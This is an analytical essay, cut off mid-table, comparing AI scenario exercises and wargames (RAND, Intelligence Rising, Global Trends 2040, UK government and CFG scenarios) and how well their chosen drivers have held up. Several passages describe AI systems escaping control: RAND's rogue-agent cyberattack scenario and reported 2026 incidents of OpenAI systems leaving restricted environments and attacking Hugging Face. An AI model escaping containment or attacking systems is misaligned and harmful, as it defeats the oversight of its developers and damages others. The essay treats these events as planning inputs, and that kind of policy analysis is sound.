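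Taiwan came up often in the games, but it did not determine how they ended. Disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI progress without stopping it. This matches the real supply chain, where a developer can keep training models on the chips it already has. An event can still change the best decision even if it doesn't determine the ending. A chip buyer who expects trouble over Taiwan should order early, even if somebody builds advanced AI either way.

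In the games, companies usually raced each other. They stressed safety to governments but often gave it a lower priority internally, according to the study, as quoted in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). A game is a good way to study this difference because the facilitator sees both what a company promises and where it puts its research effort. Outsiders rarely see both in a real company.

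In the games, governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying very powerful AI. Axios reports that the developers have become more concerned about this over time. The facilitators also saw teams reach international agreements, which later came under strain. Cybersecurity was often critical, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

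### How much the findings can support

The same small group designed the game, ran it and wrote the study. This is a particular problem where facilitators decided how one factor affected another. For example, when a team disrupted the chip supply, a facilitator had to rule on how much research would slow down. The finding that disruptions did not stop progress may therefore reflect the facilitators' rulings. The rulings could well be right, but the 43 games add little support beyond the reasons the facilitators already had for them.

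The finding about races has a similar weakness. Gruetzemacher and his co-authors say the game is about conditions that resemble a race to advanced AI. Teams allocate research effort every turn without seeing their rivals' choices, so a company that wants to slow down has to trust its rivals to do the same. That secrecy is realistic, since real developers hide their training runs from one another. But under these conditions, it isn't surprising that players raced. The agreements they reached are more informative, because the game encouraged racing.

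The players came from related circles, and many were connected to AI research or policy. People who have read the same warnings about an AI race may act one out because they think it is what would happen, or because it makes for a better game. They also lose nothing if they start a war. Running more games would not correct this if the new players came from the same circles.

These problems are common in wargaming. *Wargame Pathologies* (2019) builds on an essay by Professor Rubel, which identified five broad types of misuse. A colleague at the US Naval War College then expanded the list fourfold. The scenario, the rules, the players and the people who control the game can each distort the outcome. Intelligence Rising is unusual mainly because its developers have published enough for outsiders to see where such distortions might have occurred.

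The study is most useful as a source of hypotheses, for example that companies' safety promises to governments differ from their internal priorities. The game's form stayed largely the same over the four years, so a different team could run it again with new facilitators and have an observer record each company's promises and research choices. The Hoover Institution similarly says that wargames can help explain why an outcome occurred but do not predict what will happen, and that researchers should look for patterns across many games. It is building an open archive of games and their data for this purpose.

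### Which actors get a seat

Players represent far fewer actors in RAND's recent AI exercises than in Intelligence Rising. In the *Day After AGI* series, all players belong to the same government. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which 10 to 16 people play the senior members of the US National Security Council and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. In two turns over two hours, they discuss a crisis and recommend a response to the president. Foreign governments, developers and AI systems appear only in the briefings.

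RAND chose this design partly because the research team expects American policy on very capable AI to develop mostly in response to crises, and wanted to see what officials would need in one. The team also wanted to hear from people with varied backgrounds, and a short game that needs no preparation is easy to repeat with new groups.

In RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, the US suffers a massive cyberattack and can't tell who is responsible. About a week later in the game, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out and are spreading through the world's computer networks. Across four runs with different groups, players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. This is some evidence that the identity of the attacker is a decisive driver for the US government. The evidence would be stronger if RAND had told some groups in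 the first turn that China was responsible and others that an AI was. As it was, the players who suspected China may have been people who would favour a tougher response to anything.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a different crisis. China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months, and then a leading American company claims to have reached AGI and asks the government for support. The players' advice depended heavily on whether they thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who thought so wanted more aggressive action. Players who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

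The Centre for Future Generations dropped a very similar parameter, whether AI gives one side a decisive strategic advantage, because it thought the answer would follow from other drivers. The parameter still seems worth keeping for a national security council. But RAND's exercise couldn't show whether China would accept an understanding, because the designers had fixed China's side of the relationship instead of having someone play China.

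The single seat may also influence what the players ask for. In both scenarios, they wanted the government to better understand AI systems and what developers were doing. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists monitoring of proliferation and better biological surveillance among the proposed capabilities. These requests are sensible, but players who receive a briefing and have nobody to bargain with will naturally ask for more information. If a Chinese team or a company had also been playing, the players might have asked for something to trade.

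The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, includes a broader range of roles in its own tabletop exercise, with one player acting for the AI systems. The players, rather than the rules, therefore determine how a developer and its AI interact, although the exercise can only show what a person imagines an AI would do. Sentient Futures, a group concerned with animals and AI, adapted the exercise to explore how advanced AI might affect the animal movement. It first played the original unchanged to learn how it worked. A later version, played in Warsaw, had four rounds in three hours, with roles for meat producers, makers of alternative proteins, animal advocates, funders and the media as well as governments and AI laboratories. The organisers chose people who might influence the movement's direction and matched their roles to their expertise.

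Government bodies have run or joined exercises too. In the spring of 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a full-day exercise on AI and national security with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* says the participants came from government, academia and business. This mix gives officials access to knowledge they may lack, which matters when most experts on frontier models work for private companies.

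No chip company has a seat in the four-team version of Intelligence Rising, RAND's Robot Insurgency game or the Warsaw game. Leaving them out is sometimes reasonable. A Taiwanese chip factory under blockade has few choices, so a rule about lost production can represent it well enough. But Nvidia decides which customers get scarce chips and how hard to fight an export ban. An actor should have a seat if it has more than one realistic option, the designers don't know which it would choose, and the choice would affect the decision under study. An analysis of actors' power and objectives, such as MACTOR, can help identify these actors. Adding a fifth team, though, raises the number of pairs of teams from six to ten and leaves less time for each pair.

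### Replaying one game with one driver changed

The clearest way to test a driver in a tabletop exercise is to play the same game many times, changing only that driver. Suppose a government wants to know whether the size of the American lead over China should affect its policy on pauses. Its ministers play a game in which an American developer has briefly lost control of an unreleased model, and they must choose between a voluntary pause and a compulsory one.

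1. Write down the options before anyone plays.
2. Write two versions of the briefing. In one, the leading American developer is 12 months ahead of its nearest Chinese rival, and in the other it is two months ahead. Everything else is identical.
3. Draw lots to decide which groups play which version.
4. Give the facilitators a common script and a list of rulings, and don't tell them which result the designers expect.
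5. Have an observer record each group's choice and its reasons.
6. Compare how often the groups chose a compulsory pause in each version.

Researchers call a game like this an *experimental wargame*. The number of groups it needs depends on how large an effect the designers want to detect. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of groups that would choose a compulsory pause under each version. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs roughly

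$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

groups. If the shares are 70% and 30%, $n$ is about 21, so the test needs 42 groups. If they are 60% and 40%, it needs about 188.

Running 42 games is feasible. With 13 players in each two-hour game, they would take about 1,100 hours of players' time. Rich Girven of RAND reports that his team ran 52 games in about a year, using more than 1,400 hours. But RAND spread those games over nine scenarios, an average of fewer than six each. That was reasonable for learning about many kinds of crisis, but it left too few games to test any single driver. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total number of games in the hundreds, so a future series could focus on fewer scenarios.

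Changing only one driver is hard because players may infer that others have changed too. Players who hear that China is two months behind may conclude that export controls have failed, and respond to that instead. The designers can reduce this problem by saying in both briefings how well the controls are working. Only the first decision gives a clean comparison, because after that each group faces the consequences of its own choice and the games differ in many ways at once.

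If both sets of groups choose a compulsory pause equally often, the lead may not be decisive, or the ministers may have overlooked why it matters. Comparing the options on paper can help show which explanation is right. If that comparison shows that the lead changes the best choice, but the ministers' choices in the exercise don't change with it, officials may need to agree on a response before a crisis.

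Military planners have done something similar, though with less control. An article in War on the Rocks describes how RAND compared games about the defence of the Baltic states across different players and conditions. The games showed which parts of the problem mattered most, and analysts then studied particular capabilities in more detail with more suitable technical methods. Analysts could follow up an AI exercise in the same way. If chip deliveries changed what the players did, an engineer could estimate how long a data centre would last without new deliveries.

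Language models may make exercises much cheaper to repeat. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025) describes a platform that uses them to play war games for American intelligence officers. In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University had an AI system play the adversary in a game about an Arctic crisis, with NATO defence attachés as the human players. The institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes this as a test of whether such a system could credibly act as a state.

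Even if language models could play a credible adversary, they wouldn't be good substitutes for the ministers whose decisions are under study. A thousand runs of one model mostly repeat one player's habits, and a small change in the briefing's wording may affect the model's decisions more than the driver does. Designers could use models to try out twenty drivers cheaply and find faults in the briefings, then run the 42 human games on the driver that seems most likely to matter.

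## How this differs from geopolitical scenario work

Governments wrote scenarios about wars, alliances and trade for decades before they wrote any about AI. Designers of AI scenarios could borrow the drivers from those earlier scenarios, which would work well if relations between states determined most of what happens in AI development. Two geopolitical exercises, one written by analysts and one generated by a program, illustrate those drivers.

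### Global Trends 2040

The US National Intelligence Council, which produces long-term analysis for American intelligence agencies, began its *Global Trends* series in 1997 and published a new edition about every four years. The seventh, *Global Trends 2040*, came out in 2021 and covers the following 20 years. The council first described the underlying forces, then examined how they interact with human choices in societies, states and the international system, and finally wrote five scenarios around a few key uncertainties.

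The four *structural forces* are demographics, the environment, economics and technology. The National Intelligence Council's *Welcome to Global Trends 2040* defines such forces as "somewhat knowable or forecastable with data", so they closely resemble predetermined elements. Demographics fits this definition best. The council calls demographic shifts the most certain trends of the period, in a passage quoted in Inside Defense's *New intel report sees 'global trends' impacting potential conflicts*. This is reasonable because everyone who will be over 20 in 2040 had already been born when the report came out.

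Technology fits much less well. In the National Intelligence Council's *Technology* chapter, the analysts accept that timelines are uncertain and that the path from basic science to an important application is hard to see. Their chart of AI runs to 2060 and carries the note "AGI emergence and capability are unclear". They still grouped technology with population growth as a force that shapes the future, and chose three other questions to separate their scenarios:

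1. How severe are the global challenges ahead?
2. How do states and other actors engage with the world?
3. What do states prioritise?

The first question in the National Intelligence Council's *Scenarios for 2040* divides the report's five scenarios into two groups, rather than arranging them in a grid. The US-China rivalry is central only in the first group.

| Scenario | Global challenges | What happens |
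|---|---|---|
| Renaissance of Democracies | Gradually worse | The US leads a revival of democracies |
| A World Adrift | Gradually worse | China leads but doesn't dominate |
| Competitive Coexistence | Gradually worse | The US and China both prosper and compete in a divided world |
| Separate Silos | Severe | Globalisation breaks down and states retreat into blocs |
| Tragedy and Mobilization | Severe | Environmental disasters lead to revolutionary change from below |

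None of the three questions is about what AI will be able to do. The technology chapter includes a forecast that AI will transform almost every industry, but it discusses power mostly in terms of countries. Countries that can afford to develop AI early gain the most, and companies add to the technological advantage.

Gregory Treverton, a former chair of the council, thought the 2040 edition should also have examined some "wild cards", meaning unlikely events with large effects. A sudden jump in AI capability is an obvious candidate. Writing for the consulting firm SMA, Treverton judged that an earlier edition, *Global Trends 2015*, had done "pretty well" but had projected too many trends in a straight line.

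There may never be an eighth edition. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, abolished the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote the reports (Axios, *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff*, 2025). ODNI's *Fact Sheet* accused the group of pushing a partisan agenda and claimed that its draft of the 2025 report broke professional standards, but gave no examples. Former officials said the draft's material on climate change was an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels (Straight Arrow News, *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*, citing The New York Times). Nobody can settle this without the draft. The council has therefore published no later edition in which it could reconsider whether AI belongs in the background.

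### Wars between pairs of countries

Polyscene, a program by Abdelwahed and colleagues, searches combinations of war and peace among six countries. Its only drivers are relations between states. It places each of the 15 pairs of countries at one of four levels: neutral, tense, hostile or in conflict. It has 65 types of action, such as threats, sanctions and ceasefires, and most move a pair by one level or change a tie such as an alliance. A tense pair needs a threat, a mobilisation and an attack to reach war.

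The program also requires each story to make sense. A country may act only if the action serves one of its objectives, answers another country's action, or prepares for a later action that does either. With at most five events, this left eight combinations of wars.

The authors set the starting positions from a week of news before 1 January 2021 and compared the results with the following five years:

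| Pair | Relations at the start | In the program's scenarios | By 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran and Israel | Hostile | War | War |
| Iran and the US | Hostile | War | War |
| Iran and Ukraine | Hostile | War | Peace |
| Russia and Ukraine | Tense | War | War |
| Russia and the US | Tense | War | Peace |
| Russia and Israel | Tense | Peace | Peace |
| China and the US | Tense | Peace | Peace |
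| The other eight pairs | Neutral | Peace | Peace |

The program caught all three wars and raised two false alarms. If it had picked five of the 15 pairs at random, the chance of including all three wars would have been

$$\binom{12}{2} \Big/ \binom{15}{5} = \frac{66}{3003} \approx 2\%.$$

This sounds impressive, but chance is the wrong comparison. All five pairs that the program put at war were already hostile or tense, and only seven pairs were. Picking five of those seven at random would have caught all three wars with probability

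$$\binom{4}{2} \Big/ \binom{7}{5} = \frac{6}{21} \approx 29\%.$$

An analyst who listed the seven bad relationships would also have predicted every war, with four false alarms instead of the program's two. The program's search therefore added little to the information in its starting positions.

The program did worse on combinations of wars. All three wars overlapped in time, but it found only the overlap between Iran's wars with Israel and with the US. Some of its stories also lead to the right war through the wrong events. In its version of the Russia–Ukraine war, Ukraine appeals to Iran for support, whereas Iran supplied Russia with drones. In its simplest story of an Iran–US war, Iran strikes first, but the US struck first in June 2025.

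Abdelwahed and his co-authors used only earlier data to set the starting positions, but they chose the six countries in 2026, when they knew which had fought. They rightly present the comparison as an illustration rather than a standalone test. It shows that a short chain of events can lead from the relations of 2021 to wars that happened. It is very weak evidence that relations between states are the best drivers, because the program included no other drivers.

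### Testing the differences

The table sets both exercises beside the UK government's latest AI scenarios.

| | *Global Trends 2040* | Polyscene's wars | UK AI scenarios of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main actors | States, with companies and other groups | Six countries | Developers, governments, and the organisations and workers that use AI |
| What varies | Severity of global challenges; how actors engage; what states prioritise | Whether each pair is at war | Capability, access, security, adoption, job displacement and cooperation |
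| Background | Trends in population, environment, economics and technology | Each country's motives and the list of possible events | Some further AI progress; no new UK policy |
| Time horizon | 20 years | Up to five events, however long they take | About four years |

Five features of AI might justify different drivers: private companies lead its development, a few firms supply it, gains in its capability can speed further gains, the systems may act by themselves, and it changes within months. An analyst can test each feature by holding relations between states fixed and asking whether the feature could still change the best decision. If it couldn't, the geopolitical drivers would be enough.

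**Private companies hold the leading capability.** RAND's *On the Geopolitics of AGI* identifies companies as the organisations that may be close to AGI. But foreign companies also held the leading position in oil until governments took it from them. Iraq nationalised the Iraq Petroleum Company in 1972, when Shell owned nearly a quarter of it. A government could also nationalise an AI developer, or make it dependent on public money. The Centre for Future Generations includes nationalisation, far-reaching partnerships and state investments above $10 billion in its definition of an escalating US-China rivalry.

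A government that seizes an oilfield gets the oil, but one that nationalises an AI laboratory may lose the researchers, who can resign. The power to take over a developer also matters little until the government uses it or the developer changes its behaviour for fear of it. OpenAI paused training in 2026 because of its own accidents, and someone who had correctly predicted relations between Washington and Beijing would still not have expected those pauses. Scenarios therefore need to treat the relationship between developer and state as a separate driver, at least until a takeover happens.

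**Supply depends on a few firms.** This is the weakest of the five differences, because geopolitical planners have long studied oil exporters, canals and straits, and governments can control chip suppliers through licences. Polyscene could represent the chip supply through the countries that host it. Adding Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would raise the number of pairs from 15 to 45 and the possible combinations to about 35 trillion, though many of the new pairs, such as Iran and the Netherlands, would be irrelevant. A supplier needs separate treatment only if it makes some decisions independently of its government, such as which customers receive scarce chips.

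**AI capability can speed its own growth.** Suppose the leading developer is six months ahead when its AI systems begin to triple the speed of its research. By the time its rival reaches the same point, the leader has made 18 months of progress at the old pace. If the rival's research then also triples in speed, the leader is still six months ahead on the calendar, but the gap in capability has tripled. *Global Trends 2040* has no question whose answer would distinguish this future from one of steady progress.

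States still have a great deal of influence here. They can fund data centres, withhold chips or forbid the research. But they can't decide whether the research can be automated, so two futures with the same relations between states could differ on this. A government choosing between annual inspections and continuous monitoring would want to know which future it was in.

**The AI system may itself act.** Geopolitical work already includes actors other than states, and a government may be able to shut down a dangerous system or license the places where it runs. The difficulty is describing the system's behaviour. Polyscene separates actions, which somebody performs for a reason, from *happenings*, such as a drought. If designers model AI as an actor, they have to write down its objectives, which nobody may know. If they model it as a happening, it can cause a crisis but can't respond to what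 governments do about it. A happening is probably good enough for a contained accident. But designers need to model a system that evades attempts to stop it as an actor, and they can't work out its next move from a description of relations between states.

**Months matter in scenarios about AI.** Participants in the CIGI workshop concluded that governments should prepare for the possible arrival of AGI or more powerful AI within five years. The Centre for Future Generations considered a faster change, in which a developer goes from automating half of its AI research to having AI far beyond human ability in less than a month. METR estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled every seven months since 2019. If that continues, the length will grow more than a hundredfold in the four years between editions of *Global Trends*.

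But states can also move quickly. The US and Iran fought for three days in June 2025, though the relations that led to the fighting had developed over decades. Some AI decisions also take years to carry out, such as building a chip factory or a power connection. The right horizon therefore depends more on the decision than on the subject. A ministry that wants an alliance to secure its chips in 2040 can learn more from *Global Trends* than from a scenario for 2030, while an official who must approve a model next spring needs a scenario with a shorter horizon than either.

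### Work that combines the two

Several recent studies keep states as the main actors but assume that AI will be powerful enough to change relations between them. The most relevant to the choice of drivers is RAND's. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, chose the centralisation of AGI development as one axis and its geopolitical outcome as the other. They reviewed existing work, drafted scenarios, and revised them after 26 interviews. Two outcomes on the first axis and four on the second gave eight scenarios:

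| Effect on power | Several actors develop AGI | One actor develops AGI |
|---|---|---|
| The US gains | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| Its adversaries gain | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Both lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| AGI development stops | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Centralisation is a useful axis because it describes developers rather than states, and it could change which policy is best. If one developer is far ahead, a government can concentrate on supervising it, but if there are many developers, the government may need an international agreement.

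The second axis is mostly an outcome. American officials want to know whether the US gains or loses, but they can't plan around the answer as if it were an independent condition. Pavel and colleagues call centralisation a crucial determinant of the geopolitical outcome, partly because a single leader could gain a larger advantage. But their grid can't support the claim, since all four outcomes appear in both columns. The labels also don't separate a company that leads alone from a government that does, so the relationship between developer and state is easy to overlook.

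The study looks for extreme outcomes rather than likely ones and doesn't claim to cover every future. It also notes that most of its interviewees were AI experts, who may have paid too much attention to technology. *Global Trends 2040* could pay too little attention to it.

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, assumes that AGI is close or already exists and examines how it would affect competition between the US and China. It considers four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to have it, only one has it, and both have it. Power could shift between them through economic growth, control of information, new weapons, loss of control over AI, or political effects at home and elsewhere. AI acting by itself is therefore one of five ways their relationship could change. The study argues that AGI would not make a country dominant unless that country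 could turn it into wealth and influence, which is a good reason for scenarios to vary adoption as well as capability.

Game theorists have simplified the problem further. In a RAND model, states choose whether to accelerate AGI development, weighing the benefits of being first against the risks. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, extends such games to include shared dangers and finds that these dangers could create conditions for cooperation.

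An invented game shows how. Two states each decide whether to accelerate. A state that accelerates alone gains 10 and its rival loses 10, and if both accelerate, these effects cancel. But each state that accelerates adds a probability $r$ of a disaster that would cost both states 200. Whatever its rival does, a state that accelerates changes its own expected result by

$$10 - 200r.$$

Accelerating is therefore the better choice if $r$ is below 5%. At 3%, for example, both states accelerate and each can expect to lose 12, although neither would lose anything if both held back. An enforceable treaty would help them a great deal. If $r$ is above 5%, neither wants to accelerate and the treaty is unnecessary.

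In this game, relations between the states matter only when the technical risk is low enough to tempt them to accelerate. An exercise that varied the treaty but didn't specify the risk could conclude either that these relations matter or that they don't. The real choice is more complicated, because the two governments may disagree about $r$, and a developer may accelerate without asking either of them. Experts also disagree about whether a race would be destabilising. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers commissioned with RAND, includes one by Sarah Kreps on how faster AGI development could make relations between states more stable.

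### A blockade of Taiwan, modelled both ways

Suppose China stops ships and aircraft from leaving Taiwan, and the chipmaker TSMC can't export the chips it makes there. A foreign ministry deciding whether to join sanctions would build different scenarios from this event than a technology ministry deciding whether to buy chips early.

| | State-centred exercise | AI-centred exercise |
|---|---|---|
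| Actors | China, Taiwan, the US, Japan and other allies | Developers, chip companies, cloud companies, and the US and Chinese governments |
| What varies | Whether the US escorts ships, whether Taiwan negotiates, whether allies impose sanctions | Who gets the remaining chips, whether governments take control of them, whether AI speeds up its own research |
| What stays fixed | What AI can do and who owns the chips | The start and length of the blockade, and the absence of a wider war |
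| What it helps to decide | Sanctions, escorts and diplomacy | Chip purchases, rationing and the supervision of developers |

The war scenarios in the first version of Polyscene show how much the definition of a driver matters. With Taiwan added, the program would have 21 pairs and would record only whether each pair was at war. If users didn't count a blockade as a war, and no fighting followed, every pair would end at peace. The program discards any story that ends as expected, so it would discard the blockade story. If users did count a blockade as a war, the program would treat it as the same outcome as an invasion and return only one story for the two. Users would need a separate driver for the blockade, because a minister might send escorts in one case and not in the other.

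The same program can also start from the buyer's side. Abdelwahed and his co-authors built a second set of scenarios about shipping routes, in which the actors include shipping lines, a manufacturer and its supplier. One possible event is somebody closing a route by force. The drivers are whether the route is still closed at the end, whether ships have diverted, and whether the manufacturer has stopped a production line. The method therefore allows either approach, and the choice depends on whose decision the designers have in mind.

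For the Suez Canal, this version reproduced the diversion of ships from the Red Sea that began in December 2023. It missed the factory halts that followed in January 2024, when Tesla, Volvo and others stopped production at European plants for lack of parts. In the model, a halt comes only after a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from stock. That makes six events before the halt, and the authors allowed only five in total. A chip blockade would present the same problem. Developers could keep training on the chips they had, so a scenario that ended too early would show a closed strait and no harm to AI development.

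An invented calculation shows how the two kinds of driver combine. An American developer begins with five times the effective computing power of its Chinese rival. In a normal year, the American company doubles its chips, the Chinese company adds half as many again from factories in China, and better algorithms double what each can do with a given chip. A one-year blockade stops the American company's new chips. If it has automated its AI research, its algorithms improve three times as fast, which means three doublings in the year instead of one. Its advantage at the end of the year is then:

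| | No automated AI R&D | American developer automates AI R&D |
|---|---|---|
| **No blockade** | 6.7 to 1 | 26.7 to 1 |
| **One-year blockade** | 3.3 to 1 | 13.3 to 1 |

The blockade halves the advantage in both columns. But if research is automated, the American developer still finishes further ahead than it started. These numbers may overstate the effect of automation, because AI systems need chips to run their experiments, and a blockade might slow the research as well.

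A state-centred exercise compares the rows within one column, usually without stating which. An AI-centred exercise compares the columns within a row fixed by its briefing. Both would miss a connection between rows and columns. The Centre for Future Generations suggests that if China moved against Taiwan mainly to control chip production, it would probably be a last resort by a government that feared falling behind in AI. The state of AI would then be a cause of the blockade as well as being affected by it. Designers could look for this connection by giving some groups of players a briefing from the left-hand column and others one from the right, and letting the Chinese team in each group decide whether to start a blockade.

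## How earlier choices of drivers have held up

Enough time has passed to check three earlier choices of drivers against events: the Centre for Future Generations' list of April 2025, the UK government's list of 2023, and the drivers behind *AI 2027*. The check is partial because most of these scenarios run to 2030 or beyond, so a driver that hasn't moved yet may still have been a good choice. A list has a more serious fault if none of its drivers could represent an event that changed people's decisions.

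### The thresholds of April 2025

*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), sets thresholds for the nine parameters it kept and for those it dropped, so that people could later check whether each parameter had come true. The verdicts below are an outside judgement, not CFG's, based on public evidence up to December 2026.

| Threshold | CFG's choice | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
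| Agents reliably do routine office tasks of more than five steps | Kept | Probably met |
| AI can speed up all of AI research threefold | Kept | Cannot be judged |
| Guardrails are good enough to prevent large-scale misuse | Kept | Cannot be judged |
| A known method aligns systems that humans can't supervise | Kept | Not met |
| US lead over China of less than a year | Kept | Met |
| One developer at least a year ahead of all others | Kept | Not met |
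| Open-weight model trained with over $10^{27}$ operations | Kept | Cannot be judged |
| US and Chinese state projects above $10 billion, or similar, to win an AI race | Kept | Cannot be judged |
| Binding safety agreement among 20 countries or regions | Kept | Not met |
| A billion people use AI every week | Dropped | Almost certainly met |
| US unemployment up five points because of AI | Dropped | Not met |
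| China disrupts the supply of Taiwanese chips | Dropped | Not met |

The figure of a billion weekly users is the easiest to check. The Government Office for Science reports that ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025 and that the number had been doubling every seven months. On that trend, it had about 440 million in April 2025 and would have passed a billion around the end of the year. Even if growth slowed, people who use only other AI systems probably bring the total to a billion.

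The threefold speed-up is much harder to judge. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) cites a survey in which Anthropic's technical staff gave a median estimate of a twofold speed-up in coding. But coding is only part of research. If it takes 40% of the time, doubling its speed makes the whole process only 1.25 times as fast:

$$\frac{1}{0.6 + 0.4/2} = 1.25$$

Even instant coding would make the work only 1.67 times as fast. The work can't become three times as fast until AI can speed up more than two-thirds of it. Developers have released stronger systems since the survey, so the old figure isn't conclusive. CFG also counts the capability when nobody uses it, and outsiders can't observe unused capability.

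The evidence on the American lead is clearer. The Government Office for Science says that developers release open-weight models about three months after closed models of equal capability, and that China leads in open-weight systems. That implies a US lead of well under a year, unless American developers are withholding far better models. Chinese models had been close behind since January 2025, so this threshold had probably already been met when CFG set it.

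No binding safety agreement exists. The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither commitment restricts what anyone may develop.

Whether CFG's criteria for state projects have been met depends on what counts as a state project. The US set aside $39 billion for chip factories in 2022, and China created a chip fund of about $47 billion in 2024. If those count, both countries had met CFG's spending threshold before CFG set it. But CFG also requires both projects to aim at a decisive advantage over the other country, and governments rarely declare such an aim.

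The threshold for open-weight models has a different fault, which is that the parameter could be false even when capable open models are widespread. Developers seldom publish how much compute they used, and DeepSeek came close to the frontier at a fraction of its competitors' training costs. CFG was still right to keep open models on its list. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner expected them to fade. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), one person's grading of the essay, calls this the essay's clearest miss.

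Only two of these parameters seem to have changed from false to true since April 2025. CFG kept one of them, useful agents, and dropped the other, a billion weekly users. Two changes are too few to show that CFG kept the wrong parameters. It expected uptake to depend largely on what AI systems could do, and most governments couldn't decide what to do from the number of users alone. A bigger weakness is that public evidence can't show whether four of the nine parameters CFG kept are true, so a ministry would struggle to tell which of CFG's futures it was in.

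### Pauses and other surprises of 2026

OpenAI stopped frontier training twice in 2026 after its AI systems got out of their restricted environments. Neither CFG nor the UK government had a driver for whether developers pause.

The closest parameter on CFG's original list was whether a leading company crosses a threshold in its own safety policy without having the required safeguards, which in theory should force it to stop. CFG dropped this parameter as upstream because it was unsure whether the company would find a way to continue, and it thought a pause would mostly affect which developers led and whether a treaty followed. But scenarios should vary open questions like whether a company stops. The parameter was also too narrow because it left out pauses prompted by accidents, as OpenAI's were.

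A designer can test whether another driver already covered the pauses by holding that driver fixed and asking whether OpenAI could still have continued without pausing. All nine of CFG's parameters almost certainly had the same values the day before the September pause as the day after, so none of them implied it. CFG expected a large lead to give a developer more time for safety work, but OpenAI paused without one. The AI Futures Project estimated that the top American companies were zero to two months apart in early 2026.

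The British list comes closer, since security covers the accidents and capability covers any slowdown that results. But it doesn't distinguish a developer who stops after an accident from one who carries on. In the Take-Off scenario, people dismiss safety concerns because of the race. In Slow Burn, progress slows because of limits on compute, data and model design, not because a developer chooses to slow down. GO-Science's 2023 report mentions that March's open letter calling for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but only as background.

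An 11-day pause changes few decisions outside the company. A six-month pause could affect whether a government makes pauses compulsory, and the developers' response to accidents would probably be a decisive driver for that government. CFG's Diplomacy scenarios include a major incident that slows the growth of training, but the slowdown appears only in the stories, so readers can't see how it would combine with, say, an arms race.

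The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fits on the British scale for security, which runs from systems that often evade control to systems that stay under control. CFG's true-or-false parameters don't capture it, because nobody had a reliable alignment method before or after the attack, and the damage was far below the million deaths or $100 billion that CFG uses to define large-scale misuse.

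Neither list fits the events of November well, when the US tightened its chip controls three days before a friendly summit. The British scale for global cooperation combines shared governance standards with stable supply chains, but the two moved in opposite directions. CFG's parameters for relations between states cover only an arms race and a treaty.

### What the UK government changed

The Government Office for Science reviewed the 2023 list of drivers for its June 2026 update and concluded that the list still captured the main uncertainties. It therefore made only small changes, moving constraints such as limits on compute into the capability driver and separating labour displacement from adoption.

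The 2023 scores show why displacement needed its own scale. AI can't displace many workers unless many firms adopt it, yet "AI Disrupts the Workforce" scored only 3 out of 5 for use, compared with 5 for its successor.

| 2023 scenario | 2026 successor | Scores that changed |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Access 1 to 3; adoption 2 to 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | Capability 3 to 1 |
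| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Capability 4 to 3; safety 5 to 4; adoption 3 to 5 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Take-Off | Access 1 to 2; safety 4 to 1; adoption 5 to 4; cooperation 2 to 1 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Merged into Take-Off | |
| None | Augmented Growth | New |

Half of the 20 scores that the first four pairs have in common changed. (The office's comparison gives Slow Burn an access score of 2, but the scenario itself gives 3.) The link between controlled access and safety also weakened, with the correlation moving from −0.94 to −0.18. A minister can now use Take-Off to explore a future in which a few organisations control unsafe systems.

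The meaning of the capability scores has changed too, because the office sets its scales relative to the present. The office still uses capability as a driver but has dropped the low end of its range. It replaced the "AI Disappoints" scenario partly because it now thinks AI is unlikely to conclusively disappoint. A department that kept using the 2023 scenarios would be planning for an outcome that the office no longer considers plausible.

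In 2023 the office deliberately left out any largely favourable scenario because its scenarios contained no new UK policy, and most of the experts it consulted thought governments would have to act to manage the risks. The 2026 set still contains no new UK policy, but the office added a largely favourable scenario, Augmented Growth, to better balance risks and opportunities. Much of the improvement in that scenario comes from international safety standards and labour markets that adapt. The scenario is a useful addition because a policy designed only for bad futures might waste money or block benefits in a good one.

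The office's decision to keep its drivers is only modest evidence that it chose well in 2023, because it was reviewing its own work and headings as broad as "capability" and "security" can cover almost any event.

### *AI 2027* after its first year

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its scenario's predictions for 2025. It estimated that progress on the quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted, while most of the qualitative predictions were on pace.

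| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
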